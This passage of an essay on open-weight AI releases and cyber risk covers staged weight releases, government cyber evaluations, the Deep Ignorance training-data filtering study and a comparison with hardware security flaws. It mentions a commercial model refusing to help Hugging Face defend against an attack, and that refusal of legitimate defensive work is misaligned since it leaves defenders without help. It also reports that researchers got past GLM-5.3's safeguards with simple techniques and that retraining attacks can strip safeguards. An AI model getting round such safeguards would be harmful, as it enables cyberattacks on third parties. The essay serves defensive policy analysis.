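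A developer can also offer a model as a service first and publish the weights later. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and planned to release its weights by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* describes a joint test of the model by the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported on July 24 that the model scored 32.2%, compared with an average of 76.2% for the top American models. The result was fairly reassuring, but if it had been alarming, Moonshot would have had three days from that report to change its plans.

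Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A researcher at Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly citing safety as its reason for delaying the release of weights.

The released model's safeguards were still weak. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) could usually get past them with simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, so outside tests of the model's abilities are useful. Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 simulated multistage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model. Two weeks of testing can give partners time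 to repair their own systems, but it cannot prevent people from removing the model's safeguards.

The researcher Nathan Lambert is less worried about GLM-5.3. He observed that more than a month after its release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to it (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*), and he thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of attributed attacks is some evidence against the worst predictions, but attackers seldom announce which tools they used, and a model running on their own computers sends no records to Z.ai. Serious attacks can also take longer than a month to prepare or discover.

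### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of a model

A safeguard may last longer if the model never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested this with biology that could be relevant to weapons, using harmless questions in place of dangerous ones.

1. They searched the training documents for certain terms. The strictest filter discarded every document with at least two of them, or 8.4% of the main training set. A milder version had a small AI model check some of these documents and keep the harmless ones.
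2. They trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on filtered text and one on unfiltered text.
3. They tested what the models knew. On the original multiple-choice test, always picking the longest answer would have scored 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also used a version of the test that did not show the choices together.
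4. They tried to teach the models the missing material, using about 300 million tokens, or pieces of words, of relevant scientific text.

The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on unrelated subjects. On the filtered topic, they did no better than chance when the test did not show the answer choices together. They substantially resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining, whereas people could consistently undo earlier safeguards within several hundred. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

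The results do not show how the method would work against a well-funded attacker. The retraining took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and a government could use far more computing power. The models were also small, and the questions tested factual knowledge rather than the ability to make a weapon.

The filtered models could still use information supplied in the prompt, and they answered well when the team included a relevant scientific abstract. A second defense, which disrupts a model's processing of a chosen topic, helped prevent this. But none of the defenses withstood an attack that combined retraining with supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can find such text can also read it without the model, so the model may add little.

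It is unclear whether filtering training data would work for hacking, because people need much of the same knowledge to repair a flaw as to exploit it. Casper and colleagues list this among 16 open technical problems. They report that filtering seems to work better for whole fields of science or engineering than for general tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests. One attempt to filter the training data for gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers could help explain such differences by publishing how much data they removed and how they chose it, but they often don't.

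### How much time a closed model gives defenders

Even if one developer keeps a capable model closed, another may soon publish the weights of a similar one. UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model released in June 2026, was four to seven months behind the best closed models in cybersecurity. The gap had been six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's cyber abilities similar to those of a closed model from February.

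Both institutes compared GLM-5.2 with closed models already on the market, so their results do not show how far open models lag behind those that companies have not released.

GLM-5.3 shows how quickly an ability can spread. It built working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview about five months before it published this comparison. It initially gave the model only to selected defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities, according to Fasano and colleagues.

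The gap between the release of a closed model and a comparable open-weight model works somewhat like an embargo, but without an agreed end date. Defenders benefit only if they can use the closed model during that time and owners install the resulting patches. A flaw in an old router, for example, may still be there when the open-weight model is released.

The gap also affects a common argument for publishing, that somebody else will release a similar model anyway. If that is likely within a month, holding back one model achieves little. If other developers are six months behind, holding it back could give hospitals and waterworks time to replace some of their old equipment. Developers who make this argument should say how soon they expect the other model and why.

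### What outsiders can do with the weights

Publishing weights also lets people repair a model, study how it works internally, and repeat an experiment on exactly the same version years later. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with enabling independent safety research on a system close to the most advanced ones. O'Brien and colleagues released their models so that others could study what filtering had changed.

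Users can also correct errors in an open-weight model without waiting for the developer. Anyone with the skill and computing power can retrain the model and share the result, whereas the owner of an abandoned router may need a secret signing key to install a repair. The developer cannot prevent either useful repairs or harmful changes to the model.

Open weights also help defenders when a commercial service refuses a request. SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (July 2026) reported that Hugging Face turned to an open-weight model during an attack after a commercial model refused to help. A service's operator may struggle to tell an attacker's question from a defender's. Operators could reduce this problem by approving security teams in advance, but a small company might not think to apply until it is under attack.

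In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) recognize these benefits but argue that governments are not equipped for the risks of advanced open-weight models. They reject a simple choice between open and closed models. The experiments support a more selective approach, since a model can be open and still lack some dangerous knowledge.

### How far the comparison with security flaws holds

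| Feature | Flawed chip or old device | Flawed open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | Falls as owners scrap them | Can grow, because copying costs almost nothing |
| Corrected version | Protects people who buy it | Protects people who choose to switch |
| Repair by outsiders | Often impossible without the maker's signing key | Possible with enough skill and computing power |
| Likely victim | Usually the owner, sometimes strangers | The user, or strangers if the user is the attacker |
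| Effect of warning owners or users | They can isolate or replace the device | Helps with errors and planted behavior, but not with removable safeguards |
| Checking for the flaw | Usually a matter of identifying the model and version | Harder, because behavior varies and altered copies may differ |

The comparison works best for errors and planted behavior. As with checkm8, the developer can correct only the next version, and people who already have the product need to know what is wrong with it. The advice from earlier cases mostly still applies: whoever discloses the flaw should name the affected versions, tell the companies that build on them, and describe what users can do today.

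Removable safeguards are closer to the flaws in the Project Basecamp controllers, which accepted commands from anyone who could reach them because their makers had designed them that way. Open-weight models are also designed so that anyone can alter them. Giving every such model a CVE number would show only that its weights are public. But while a factory can put a controller behind a firewall, a hospital has no control over an attacker's copy of a model and can only protect its own computers.

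Attackers may have little use for an old model once a more capable one is available, even though the old weights still work. But a company may keep the same old model in a product for years because replacing it would mean repeating all the tests. A warning about the model's errors can therefore remain useful long after its hacking ability has stopped mattering.
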